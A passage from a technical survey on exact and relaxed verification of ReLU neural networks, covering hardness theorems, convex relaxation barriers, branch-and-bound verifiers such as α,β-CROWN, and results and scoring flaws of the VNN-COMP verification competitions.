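regions, where C(U, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the U hyperplanes. For 30 neurons and two inputs this gives 466 regions, far fewer than a billion, and removing ten neurons leaves 211. The saving is a factor of about 2.2, where the simple count promised 1,024. This is little comfort for images, though. When d is at least U the sum equals 2ᵁ again.

A search can also stop before it has fixed every neuron. In the two-neuron example f = 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), suppose the verifier first splits on z₁. Where z₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second at most 2, so f is at least 0.5 and that branch needs no further split. The other branch needs a second split, so the search ends with three parts instead of one for each of the four patterns. If the constant were 3.5, linear bounds would prove f ≥ 0.5 without any split, although both neurons would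 still be unstable.

The factor 2ᵏ is therefore a poor predictor of how much time pruning saves. The time saved also depends on how far the removed neurons' ranges extended on both sides of zero.

### Random noise in the weights

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026), a single-author technical report, uses a theorem to test whether hard networks are hard because of exact coincidences among their weights. If they were, a little randomness would remove the difficulty, and trained networks might escape it because their weights are irregular. In the theorem's setting, an opponent chooses a network, random noise slightly shifts every weight and bias, and the verifier's running time is averaged over the noise.

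The proof encodes a 3-SAT formula with four ReLUs per clause. For a formula with m clauses, the largest output over all inputs between 0 and 1 is

(m − s)/3,

where s is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. By an earlier theorem, it is already NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. The largest outputs in these two cases differ by at least m/30, a gap that widens as the formula grows. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at a noise level of 1/2,048 it is almost always too small to change the answer. The probability that it does is at most e^(−m/8).

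No sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. Irregular weights alone do not make verification easy. However, the starting network is a worst case, and the result does not predict running times on networks trained from data. Soltanalian notes that the theorem also does not rule out fast methods when few neurons are unstable, when the number of inputs is fixed, or when training has produced large margins.

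### The single-neuron barrier

Relaxations avoid exponential search by giving up completeness, and a second group of theorems limits how tight their bounds can be. A single-neuron relaxation replaces each ReLU separately with a convex set of pairs (z, r), and the triangle is the tightest such set. No single-neuron relaxation can therefore give a better bound than the triangle programme whose l and u are the tightest that triangles allow. Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier. In the two-neuron example, the barrier is −0.5, while the true minimum is 0.5.

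Single-neuron bounds depend on the network as well as the function it computes, so a different network for the same function might avoid the loss of precision. Baader and colleagues asked which functions have a network whose bounds are exact on every box of inputs. They considered continuous piecewise linear functions, the only kind a ReLU network can compute.

Tighter relaxations can handle more functions of one input. Intervals can handle every function that only rises or only falls, but not |x|. Linear bounds and triangles can also handle every convex function. Joint constraints on a whole layer can handle every piecewise linear function of one input, using a network with a single hidden layer.

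With two inputs, single-neuron relaxations fail on something as simple as max(x, y). The proof zooms in on a point where x = y and no ReLU does anything except, perhaps, switch along the line x = y. There, any network for the maximum simplifies to y + ReLU(x − y), and the simplification never loosens the triangle bounds. It is then enough to check this one small network on the square from 0 to 1. The triangle's upper line gives

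y + ReLU(x − y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), although the maximum of two numbers between 0 and 1 is never more than 1.

The theorem concerns exact bounds on every box, but a certificate requires much less. An earlier result, which Baader and colleagues cite, shows that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any positive tolerance, some ReLU network computes the function to within that tolerance and has interval bounds that are also correct to within it. If a small error is acceptable, suitable networks therefore exist even for the loosest relaxation, though the result doesn't show whether training can find them.

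### A barrier for joint constraints

Constraints on several neurons together bound max(x, y) exactly, but they cannot bound every network exactly if the relaxation treats one layer at a time. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves this even for the strongest such relaxation, which computes the exact convex hull for all the layer's neurons together. For any error T, however large, there is a network for which this relaxation gives a lower bound at least T below the true minimum.

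The construction needs only one input, x, between −1 and 1. The first layer has two neurons:

r₁ = ReLU(x + 1) = x + 1

r₂ = ReLU(x)

As x increases, the point (r₁, r₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turns towards (2, 1). The rest of the network computes

f = 2T|r₁ − 1| + 2T|r₂ − 1/2|,

with two ReLUs for each absolute value. Everywhere on this bent path f is at least T. But the relaxation passes a convex set on to the next layer, and a convex set that contains both ends of the path also contains the point halfway between them, (1, 1/2). At that point f = 0, so the lower bound cannot be above 0. Later constraints cannot remove the false point, because they no longer have access to x.

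A relaxation that covers several layers at once could keep that link, but Mao and colleagues show that this can fail too. They insert layers that only copy their input, until the relaxation can no longer span both halves of the network. The result holds for any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them. A relaxation that covers the entire network is exact, but computing it amounts to solving the original problem. They also formalised their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

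Splitting the input removes the error. If the verifier treats x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 separately, each part of the path is straight and the lower bound rises to T in both. Branch and bound relies on this effect. Stronger relaxations can need fewer parts. For the maximum of d numbers, Mao and colleagues show that a search with single-neuron relaxations needs 2^(d−1) parts to obtain exact bounds (524,288 for d = 20), while joint constraints need only one.

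In general, the theorem guarantees only that the joint relaxation needs no more parts than the single-neuron search in the worst case. The comparison assumes that the single-neuron search continues until every neuron is stable, whereas a practical verifier stops as soon as its bound is positive. Each part also takes longer with joint constraints, so fewer parts do not guarantee a shorter running time.

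### Why fewer neurons can be harder

The pattern count favours pruning, since fewer unstable neurons mean fewer cases. The results on relaxations complicate this, because extra neurons can improve a bound without changing the function. Let L and H be the true lowest and highest values of an output y over the region. Mao and colleagues append two ReLUs that compute

L + ReLU(y − L) − ReLU(y − H).

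This equals y whenever y lies between L and H, and otherwise stays within those limits. The larger network computes the same function on the region, and the joint relaxation now bounds it exactly. But the construction requires knowing L and H beforehand, and they are what the verifier was supposed to find. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the construction isn't practical.

They present this exactness as something single-neuron relaxations cannot achieve, but the contrast is weaker than it seems. The impossibility result for max(x, y) demands exact bounds on every box, and their construction gives them on one chosen region. For one region, plain intervals can do the same if the two ReLUs follow one another:

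H − ReLU(H − L − ReLU(y − L)).

The inner ReLU is never negative, so the outer one outputs at most H − L, and the result stays between L and H.

A more useful example needs no advance knowledge. A network can compute |x| with one ReLU or with two:

|x| = 2ReLU(x) − x = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For x between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 0. If every ReLU has a lower line of slope 0, the network with one ReLU has the lower bound −x, which falls to −1, while the network with two has the exact bound 0. Slope 1 also gives −1 and 0. Merging the two neurons into one therefore halves the number of patterns in the simple count but makes the bound worse. Baader and colleagues prove a general version for convex functions of one input that have no flat piece. With the lower slope fixed at 0, the network of this type that gives exact bounds has one more ReLU than the function has bends.

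Optimising the slope removes the disadvantage, as it did for ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.1. Whether a smaller network is easier to certify can therefore depend on the verifier. In practice, pruning also changes the function, which may make certification easier or harder by far more than this disadvantage does.

Deleting individual weights has even less support from theory. Soltanalian's hardness proof uses networks in which every hidden neuron has at most three incoming weights, so sparse connections alone do not make verification easy in the worst case. If the number of unstable neurons stays below a fixed limit, however, computing time grows polynomially with the size of the rest of the network.

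These theorems do not determine how large each effect is in trained networks. They are compatible with the large, mostly stable networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified, and also with a small network that every verifier fails on. The barrier results show that, for any given T, some network has an error larger than T, but they do not show how large the error is on a typical image classifier. That error depends on the weights that training produces, so researchers have to measure it.

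## Experiments that improve the verifier and leave the network unchanged

Running several verifiers on the same trained network is one way to measure how much precision a relaxation loses. If one verifier certifies more images than another, it has found better proofs about the same function.

### Solving the triangle relaxation exactly

In 2019, most fast verifiers used linear bounds that were looser than the triangle relaxation. Salman and colleagues tested how much solving that relaxation exactly would improve verification. They used its tightest version, with separate linear programmes for each neuron's lower and upper bounds, and ran the programmes for each layer in parallel on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time.

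They compared the result with a fast linear-bound method, an attack and a mixed-integer programme. The last is a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. It gives an exact answer if it finishes, and they set its time limit to one hour. These are the results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, with their robust errors converted to accuracies:

| Training and ε | Verified, linear bounds | Verified, exact triangle | Verified, mixed-integer | Robust accuracy under attack |
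|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| Certified, 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 86.6% |

For the first two networks, the exact triangle closed less than a fifth of the gap between the linear bounds and the attack. Part of that gap could be failures that the attack missed. But for the adversarially trained network, the mixed-integer programme certified a further 27% of the test images as robust, which no method limited to triangles could have done.

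In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest radius that each method could certify around each of ten images. For MNIST networks from ordinary or adversarial training, the attack found failures only at radii 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified ones. For networks from certified training the factor was below 1.5, and for CIFAR-10 networks it was between 1.5 and 2. Ten images are a small sample, but the pattern matches the table. Salman and colleagues concluded that faster ways of solving the same relaxation would not be enough. The alternatives they suggested included combining relaxation with branch and bound.

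### Passing the limit with tighter inequalities

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues responded a year later with their inequalities over a neuron's individual inputs. They tested FastC2V and the slower OptC2V on seven networks. For four of these networks, the table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images were certified, with the average time per image in brackets. The triangle column comes from solving linear programmes for every neuron, as in the 2019 experiment.

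| Network and ε | DeepPoly | Triangle | FastC2V | OptC2V | Attack found no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200, 0.015 | 259 (6 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 392 (57 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.12 | 162 (1 s) | 242 (23 s) | 274 (5 s) | 436 (55 s) | 746 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, 2/255 | 359 (3 s) | 373 (38 s) | 390 (15 s) | 398 (105 s) | 482 |
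| MNIST, large convolutional, 0.3 | 652 (7 s) | 743 (25 s) | 691 (16 s) | 771 (102 s) | 831 |

FastC2V certified more images than the triangle relaxation on six of the seven networks. The exception was the large convolutional network, which came from certified training. On the nine-layer network, FastC2V took about a fiftieth of the time that the triangle relaxation did. It used a single round of updates, replacing a neuron's upper line with a tighter inequality wherever the current solution violated that inequality.

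A verifier can therefore exceed the precision limit of the triangle relaxation without much more computation. But on the nine-layer network, OptC2V still left 383 images undecided after spending almost an hour on each.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound divides the problem into cases, but only where the bound is still too loose:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, the proof is finished.
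2. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one with z ≤ 0 and one with z ≥ 0. The neuron is linear in each, so it no longer needs a relaxation.
3. Compute a lower bound for each subproblem. Set aside those with a positive bound and put the others in a queue.
4. Take a subproblem from the queue and split it on another unstable neuron. Continue until the queue is empty, the verifier finds an adversarial example or time runs out.

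The method is sound because every input in the ball belongs to at least one subproblem. It is complete because the verifier can exactly solve any subproblem that has no unstable neurons left.

In the two-neuron example f = 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), linear bounds over the whole square give −0.5, so the verifier has to split. Suppose it starts with z₁ = x₁ + x₂. Where z₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and only the second needs its upper line:

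f ≥ 2.5 − (z₂/2 + 1) = 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 ≥ 0.5.

This proves the first half. Where z₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs z₁:

f ≥ 2.5 − z₁ − (z₂/2 + 1) = 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≥ −0.5.

The bound is no better than before, so the verifier splits this half on z₂. Both parts are then linear, with a minimum of 0.5, which completes the proof. The tree of splits has three leaves, and the verifier computed five bounds.

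The order of the splits can greatly affect the size of the tree, so verifiers score the unstable neurons to decide which to split next. One common score estimates how much a neuron's relaxation loosens the final bound. It multiplies the height of the upper line at z = 0, which is −lu/(u − l), by the size of the neuron's weight in the linear bound. It counts only neurons whose upper line the bound uses. Both neurons in the example score 1, so the verifier can split either one first.

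### How β-CROWN enforces a split

In the example, the verifier used the condition z₁ ≤ 0 only to replace the ReLU with 0. It then minimised over the whole square, including points where z₁ > 0. This did no harm there, but it often makes the bound too loose. Consider again

h = ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.1, for x from −1 to 1,

whose true minimum is 0.1. In the half where x ≥ 0, h = x/2 + 0.1. If the verifier minimises this over the whole range, it gets −0.4, at a point that lies outside the half.

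β-CROWN, a method from 2021, enforces the condition with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since x ≥ 0 in this half, subtracting βx can only lower the expression:

h ≥ x/2 + 0.1 − βx.

With β = 1/2 the x terms cancel, and the bound is exactly 0.1. The other half works the same way with +βx.

For a network, suppose that the linear bound on the margin is a·x + c and the split requires g·x + q ≤ 0. For every β ≥ 0, the number

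(a + βg)·x₀ + c + βq − ε(|a₁ + βg₁| + … + |aₙ + βgₙ|)

is then a valid lower bound on the subproblem. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, prove that with a single such constraint, the best β gives the exact minimum of a·x + c over the part of the ball that satisfies it.

β-CROWN gives every split neuron its own multiplier and adds it to that neuron's coefficient during the backward computation. It improves the multipliers by gradient steps, and α,β-CROWN optimises them together with the slopes α.

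This design suits graphics processors, which can handle many subproblems at once because each requires the same matrix operations on different numbers. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) ran α,β-CROWN with batches of 512 or 1,024 subproblems. Zhou and colleagues compared a general-purpose solver for linear programmes with their own graphics-processor routine for tightening bounds inside branch and bound. The solver took 2.47 seconds per round even when they stopped it after ten iterations, while their routine took 0.0028 seconds. The average error was below 0.001 for both.

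### Using the splits to tighten hidden bounds

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN usually compute the bounds l and u for hidden neurons once, before the first split, and reuse them in every subproblem. These bounds are valid but looser than necessary, because each subproblem covers only part of the ball. Recomputing them takes too long. Zhou and colleagues put the time at up to 10 seconds per subproblem for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, and a search may need thousands of subproblems.

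Their method, Clip-and-Verify, uses inequalities that the verifier already has. Suppose that a subproblem requires z ≤ 0 for some neuron, and the initial computation gave the linear bound A·x + c ≤ z. Every input in the subproblem must then satisfy A·x + c ≤ 0. There are two ways to use this:

- Relaxed clipping shrinks the ball to the smallest box that contains all inputs satisfying the inequality. It then re-evaluates the stored linear bounds over that box, which takes about 0.3 seconds for the network above.
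- Complete clipping applies the inequality directly to the bounds of selected hidden neurons, using the multiplier formula. It gives tighter bounds and takes longer.

For example, if x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1 and must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, neither can exceed 0. Relaxed clipping therefore reduces the square to a quarter of its area, and the range of x₁ − x₂ shrinks from [−2, 2] to [−1, 1]. Some splits don't shrink the box at all. In the two-neuron example, the condition z₁ ≤ 0 means x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which still allows the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the box and the range of z₂ stay the same.

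The largest reductions in the number of subproblems were on benchmarks where the verifier splits the input box instead of the neurons:

| Benchmark | Subproblems, α,β-CROWN | Subproblems, complete clipping | Total time, α,β-CROWN | Total time, complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

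The number of subproblems alone is a poor measure of speed. On lsnc, a set of problems about neural controllers, complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems but cut the time by only 27%. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems, yet the total time rose by 80%. Relaxed clipping removed fewer subproblems on nn4sys but cut the time to 1,194 seconds.

On a much harder control problem involving a small flying robot, α,β-CROWN produced no result after three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours with 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping in 22 hours with 1.1 billion. These proofs cover large ranges of physical states rather than perturbation balls, but they show that tighter bounds can make a difficult problem feasible to verify.

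On image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons, the gains were smaller. For a set of CIFAR-100 problems, clipping raised the number certified from 119 to 126 and reduced the average time from 8.2 to 6.6 seconds. An attack ruled out all but 168 problems. For problems on Tiny ImageNet, a larger image collection, the number rose from 135 to 140 of a possible 157, and the average time rose slightly too. (The averages include only certified problems, so a method that certifies harder ones can look slower.)

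Zhou and colleagues also combined clipping with BICCOS, a method that adds further inequalities during the search, and certified 131 of the CIFAR-100 problems and 144 of the Tiny ImageNet ones. For CNN-B-Adv, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the combination certified 51.5% of the images at ε = 2/255, compared with 47% for β-CROWN alone. The attack showed that at most 65% of the images could be certified.

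### Skipping steps in the search

Branch and bound computes a bound at every node of the tree, even though most bounds near the root are negative and lead only to another split. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to skip those nodes. Their verifier, BMiner, splits several neurons at once, checks a node further down, and then searches for the shallowest node on that path with a positive bound. It queues the branches it passed on the way down, so the proof still covers the whole ball.

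One version of BMiner doubles the length of its jumps. The other uses previous bounds to estimate the depth at which the bound will turn positive. If the bound is −4 before any split and −3 after two splits, it has risen by 0.5 per split, so the verifier tries depth 8 next.

This works best if the bound never falls along a path. With α,β-CROWN the bound occasionally falls, because the search for slopes can end with worse values after a split. Ren and colleagues found that more than 97% of the paths had no such fall for four of their five networks, and 72% had none for the fifth. When the bound does fall, BMiner takes longer but remains sound.

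The BMiner experiments used 500 problems, 100 for each of two MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds. The version of BMiner that estimates depth took 17% to 29% less time than α,β-CROWN on average, depending on the network. Its best result was 44.7% less time, and its worst was 16.7% more. The version with doubling jumps took only about 4% less time. The better version of BMiner certified 373 of the problems, compared with 364 for α,β-CROWN.

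If the leaves stay the same, even skipping every inner node saves only just under half of the bound computations, because a tree in which every split has two branches has one fewer inner node than it has leaves. The verifier still has to prove every leaf. A search for adversarial examples has no such limit, because it can stop at the first one. Oliva, a verifier that orders its search to find them quickly, found adversarial examples for 44 of the 500 problems, while α,β-CROWN found them for 7. But Oliva certified only 284 problems.

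### Where more computing time stops helping

Liao and colleagues tested how much a longer time limit helps by running α,β-CROWN on seven networks with limits of 10, 30 and 2,000 seconds per image. They used 100 test images for each network, so one percentage point is one image. In the first column, "5 × 100" means five layers of 100 neurons each.

| Network | ε | ReLUs | 10 s | 30 s | 2,000 s | Upper limit from attacks |
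|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5 × 100 | 0.026 | 500 | 33% | 35% | 40% | 90% |
| MNIST 5 × 200 | 0.015 | 1,000 | 46% | 49% | 50% | 96% |
| MNIST 8 × 100 | 0.026 | 800 | 23% | 28% | 28% | 86% |
| MNIST 8 × 200 | 0.015 | 1,600 | 35% | 36% | 37% | 91% |
| MNIST 6 × 500 | 0.035 | 3,000 | 41% | 43% | 44% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 2/255 | 16,634 | 34% | 40% | 42% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 8/255 | 107,496 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

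On the first six networks, raising the time limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds let the verifier verify at most five more images, and on the 8 × 100 network it added none. The number of subproblems a verifier can process grows in proportion to the time, but the number it must process can double with each further level of splitting. A limit 67 times as long therefore allows only about six more levels if every branch has to be split again.

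The ResNet is by far the largest network, yet α,β-CROWN decided every image in about two seconds. The ResNet came from certified training and classified only 29% of the unperturbed images correctly. On the smallest network, with 500 ReLUs, half of the images remained undecided even with the longest time limit.

Other complete verifiers also did badly on the 5 × 100 network. With a limit of 10,000 seconds, a full mixed-integer programme certified 40% of the images, and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, certified 28%. The best of them, nnenum, certified 49% but averaged 83 minutes per image.

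### Making only a few neurons exact

Liao and colleagues got past this point by spending the computing time differently. They start from the mixed-integer description of an unstable ReLU, which adds a variable s that must be 0 or 1:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ us, r ≤ z − l(1 − s).

If s = 0, these constraints force r to be 0, and if s = 1, they force r to equal z. If s may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe exactly the triangle. A verifier can therefore choose whether to describe each neuron exactly or relax it. With K exact neurons, the solver has at most 2ᴷ cases to consider.

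A partial mixed-integer programme encodes only a few neurons exactly. The verifier solves such programmes for every neuron, layer by layer, to tighten the bounds l and u. On the 5 × 100 network, the programmes for neurons in the second layer encode 48 neurons exactly. Those for the third layer encode at least 21, and those for later layers encode fewer, because the programmes grow with depth.

To choose which neurons to make exact, the verifier first solves the programme using only triangle relaxations. The solution gives each neuron an input z and an output r, and the neuron's score measures how much the result would change if r were replaced with ReLU(z). Liao and colleagues prove that this score is never lower than the real improvement from making that neuron exact, so a neuron with score 0 can stay relaxed without loss. In one test on CNN-B-Adv, this rule needed 10 exact neurons to reach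 the precision that a scoring rule adapted from branch and bound reached with 22.

Making a high-scoring neuron exact does not always improve the bound. In the two-neuron example, one solution of the triangle programme is x = (1, 0), where both neurons have input 1 and relaxed output 1.5, so each scores 0.5. Making only z₁ exact leaves the bound at −0.5, because the half where z₁ ≥ 0 still has that bound. The bound rises to 0.5 only when both neurons are exact.

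The complete verifier, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, then applies partial programmes to the images still undecided. On the five MNIST networks, it left 8 to 15 of the 100 images undecided, compared with 46 to 58 for α,β-CROWN given 2,000 seconds. Its average time was also shorter, ranging from 46 seconds on the smallest network to 402 seconds on the 6 × 500 network. On CNN-B-Adv, it reduced the number of undecided images from 20 to 11 in about the same time. The times come from different hardware, since the partial programmes ran on 20 processor threads and α,β-CROWN ran on graphics processors.

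On the four smaller MNIST networks, most of this gain appears to come from tighter hidden bounds. An older variant of β-CROWN, which uses full mixed-integer programmes to tighten those bounds before it starts branching, left 13, 9, 21 and 16 images undecided, compared with 13, 8, 15 and 8 for Hybrid MILP. The selection of neurons matters more as networks grow, and the older variant could not handle the 6 × 500 network or CNN-B-Adv.

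These results also show that we can conclude little about a network's robustness from an undecided image. On the 5 × 100 network, α,β-CROWN left 50 images undecided after up to 2,000 seconds each. Hybrid MILP certified at least 37 of them, so the network was robust on those images. The 13 images that Hybrid MILP left undecided may also be safe, or they may have adversarial examples that the attacks missed.

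## What the verification competitions show about scale and trust

Most of the experiments so far come from developers who tested their own verifiers on networks and time limits they chose. Since 2020, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has run many verifiers on the same problems. Its results show more broadly how large a network can be before verifiers fail, and how little evidence usually supports a "verified" answer.

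### Rules and scoring

Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with 100 test images. Many of the properties are robustness claims about a perturbation ball, while others concern aircraft controllers or power grids. The organisers run every tool on rented computers. Each team picks one of three machines that cost the same, two of which have a graphics processor.

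A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and 0 for no answer. It loses 150 for a wrong answer, which cancels fifteen correct ones. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 and the others a proportional share, so a benchmark with 18 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. A tool with a negative total on a benchmark scores 0 there. Tools get no extra points for finishing before the time limit.

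Teams choose their tools' settings before the final test sets become public, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), but they can see the networks much earlier. In *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, Wooding (2026) announced deadlines of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for final tool scripts, which left more than seven weeks for tuning. Teams mainly can't see the choice of instances, which depends on a random seed.

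### Results in 2025 and 2026

Eight teams entered the 2025 competition, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The competition had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones. α,β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound verifier from the previous section, came first, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

The organisers presented the next results in July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that thirteen tools competed on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck, a newcomer, was close behind with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. PyRAT solved 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637.

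The 94% of instances that α,β-CROWN solved include 1,982 proved properties and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of all instances came from safeNLP, a benchmark of tiny text classifiers on which the two leading verifiers solved every instance. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91%. The table shows its results on nine of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
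|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| cGAN image generators | 0.5–68 million | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CORA image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
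| ACAS Xu aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP text classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

No benchmark remained mostly unsolved, but no tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are nearly all restricted to +1 and −1. One new benchmark consists of networks produced by certified training. Its proposer had run α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of these networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 2,994 timed out. He then picked 60 instances, including 18 that had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, Vibecheck solved 33, and no other tool solved more than 20.

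The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, show roughly how much the elaborate searches contribute. It runs a standard attack, then computes linear bounds with optimised slopes, and never splits a neuron. It proved 544 properties, about a quarter of α,β-CROWN's total. The comparison favours the complex tools because the proposers of several benchmarks had removed instances that linear bounds alone could prove. On unfiltered benchmarks, the simple method was sometimes enough. For example, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances on a benchmark of malware classifiers.

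### Which networks the proofs cover

VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, was the largest network in the competition. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the VGG16 properties, and three other tools proved at least 15. Some of these properties allow a change to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG16, but α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their instances undecided.

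Newer kinds of network appear mostly as scaled-down versions. The transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their proposers made them small because transformers are hard to verify, and also replaced one type of internal normalisation with another. The same team replaced the main part of a YOLOv2-based object detector with a much smaller network. The larger CIFAR-100 classifier is nearly a standard ResNet-18, but its proposers reduced the difficulty by dropping two of the four models they had used in 2022.

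As with pruning, the proofs cover only the networks given to the verifiers. In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a classifier with 128 hidden neurons then labels. The verifiers check only the classifier, not the language model. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe requires a proof about a large language model.

The regions can also be very small. In the MetaRoom benchmark, which concerns cameras on indoor robots, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties, but typical properties allow the camera to move by only a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by only 0.00025 degrees.

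The people who choose the problems often enter tools of their own. In 2026, teams or organisers with an entry proposed 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team alone proposed seven. VNN-COMP's rules then allow tool participants to vote on which benchmarks count. This doesn't always make the problems easier, since the α,β-CROWN team removed instances that its own basic method could prove. But the 94% is a share of selected problems, so it doesn't measure the chance of certifying a network from ordinary use.

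### Whether one verifier is enough

In 2026, α,β-CROWN had the best or joint-best score on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks. The lower-ranked tools have clearly different strengths. n2v ranked fourth in counterexamples but tenth in proofs. On Tiny ImageNet, NNV and PyRAT proved similar numbers of properties (80 and 75), but PyRAT found 35 counterexamples and NNV found 10. nnenum solved every instance of two benchmarks but only 12% of the CORA instances.

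Other verifiers can prove some properties that the winner, α,β-CROWN, misses. On the smallest network that Liao and colleagues tested, nnenum certified more images than α,β-CROWN, though it needed far more time. Someone who needs a particular proof and has the time should therefore try more than one verifier.

### "Verified" answers without evidence

When a tool reports that a property fails, it must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network. A report that the property holds comes with no evidence, and the organisers count it as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

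SobolBox shows how weak this check is. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports "verified" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound. Yet in 2026 SobolBox received credit for 204 of them and two penalties, and it scored 100 on two benchmarks. On the image generators it had nine "verified" answers, one more than either leading tool could prove.

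The vision transformer benchmark raises the same problem. The tool ACT took first place by answering "verified" on all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's proposers had removed images for which a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. Since nobody found a counterexample, a program that always printed "verified" would have earned the same score. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but it solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances and received ten penalties elsewhere, so I would want an independent check before relying on the 77 extra answers.

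NNV and n2v include a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so some "verified" answers may not be proofs.

The penalty count includes invalid and missing counterexamples as well as false certificates, so it doesn't measure how many false certificates the tools issued. Of the 1,135 penalties in 2026, 955 went to Agate, whose developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 86 on safeNLP, which reduced its score there to 0. Without them it would have finished third instead of fourth.

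### Benchmarks with known answers

SoundnessBench tests soundness more directly. The α,β-CROWN team built its networks with adversarial examples hidden where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. In the 2025 version, every instance had such an example, so any "verified" answer probably meant a bug. The 2026 version appears to include some robust instances, because five tools each verified 14 of its 60 instances.

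α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples in this benchmark, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT 7. SuperSimple's standard attack found none. These networks are artificial, but they show how badly an attack can overestimate robustness. NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN one, on a benchmark that its own team had proposed. That single penalty cost it first place there.

The other benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns logic formulas into networks much as the NP-completeness proof does. The right answer is known in advance for each of its 100 formulas, half of which have a satisfying assignment. Four tools solved all 100 formulas, which have up to 100 variables. NP-completeness does not rule out success at this size.

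Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using such known answers for scoring, but have not yet done so. For now, even here, a false "verified" answer is penalized only if some tool finds the counterexample.

### Rounding errors and contradictory verdicts

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but the organisers check counterexamples by running the network with rounded numbers. Earlier competitions allowed for this difference by accepting counterexamples that slightly violated the stated conditions. This enlarged the region where a counterexample counted, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the version with loosened conditions.

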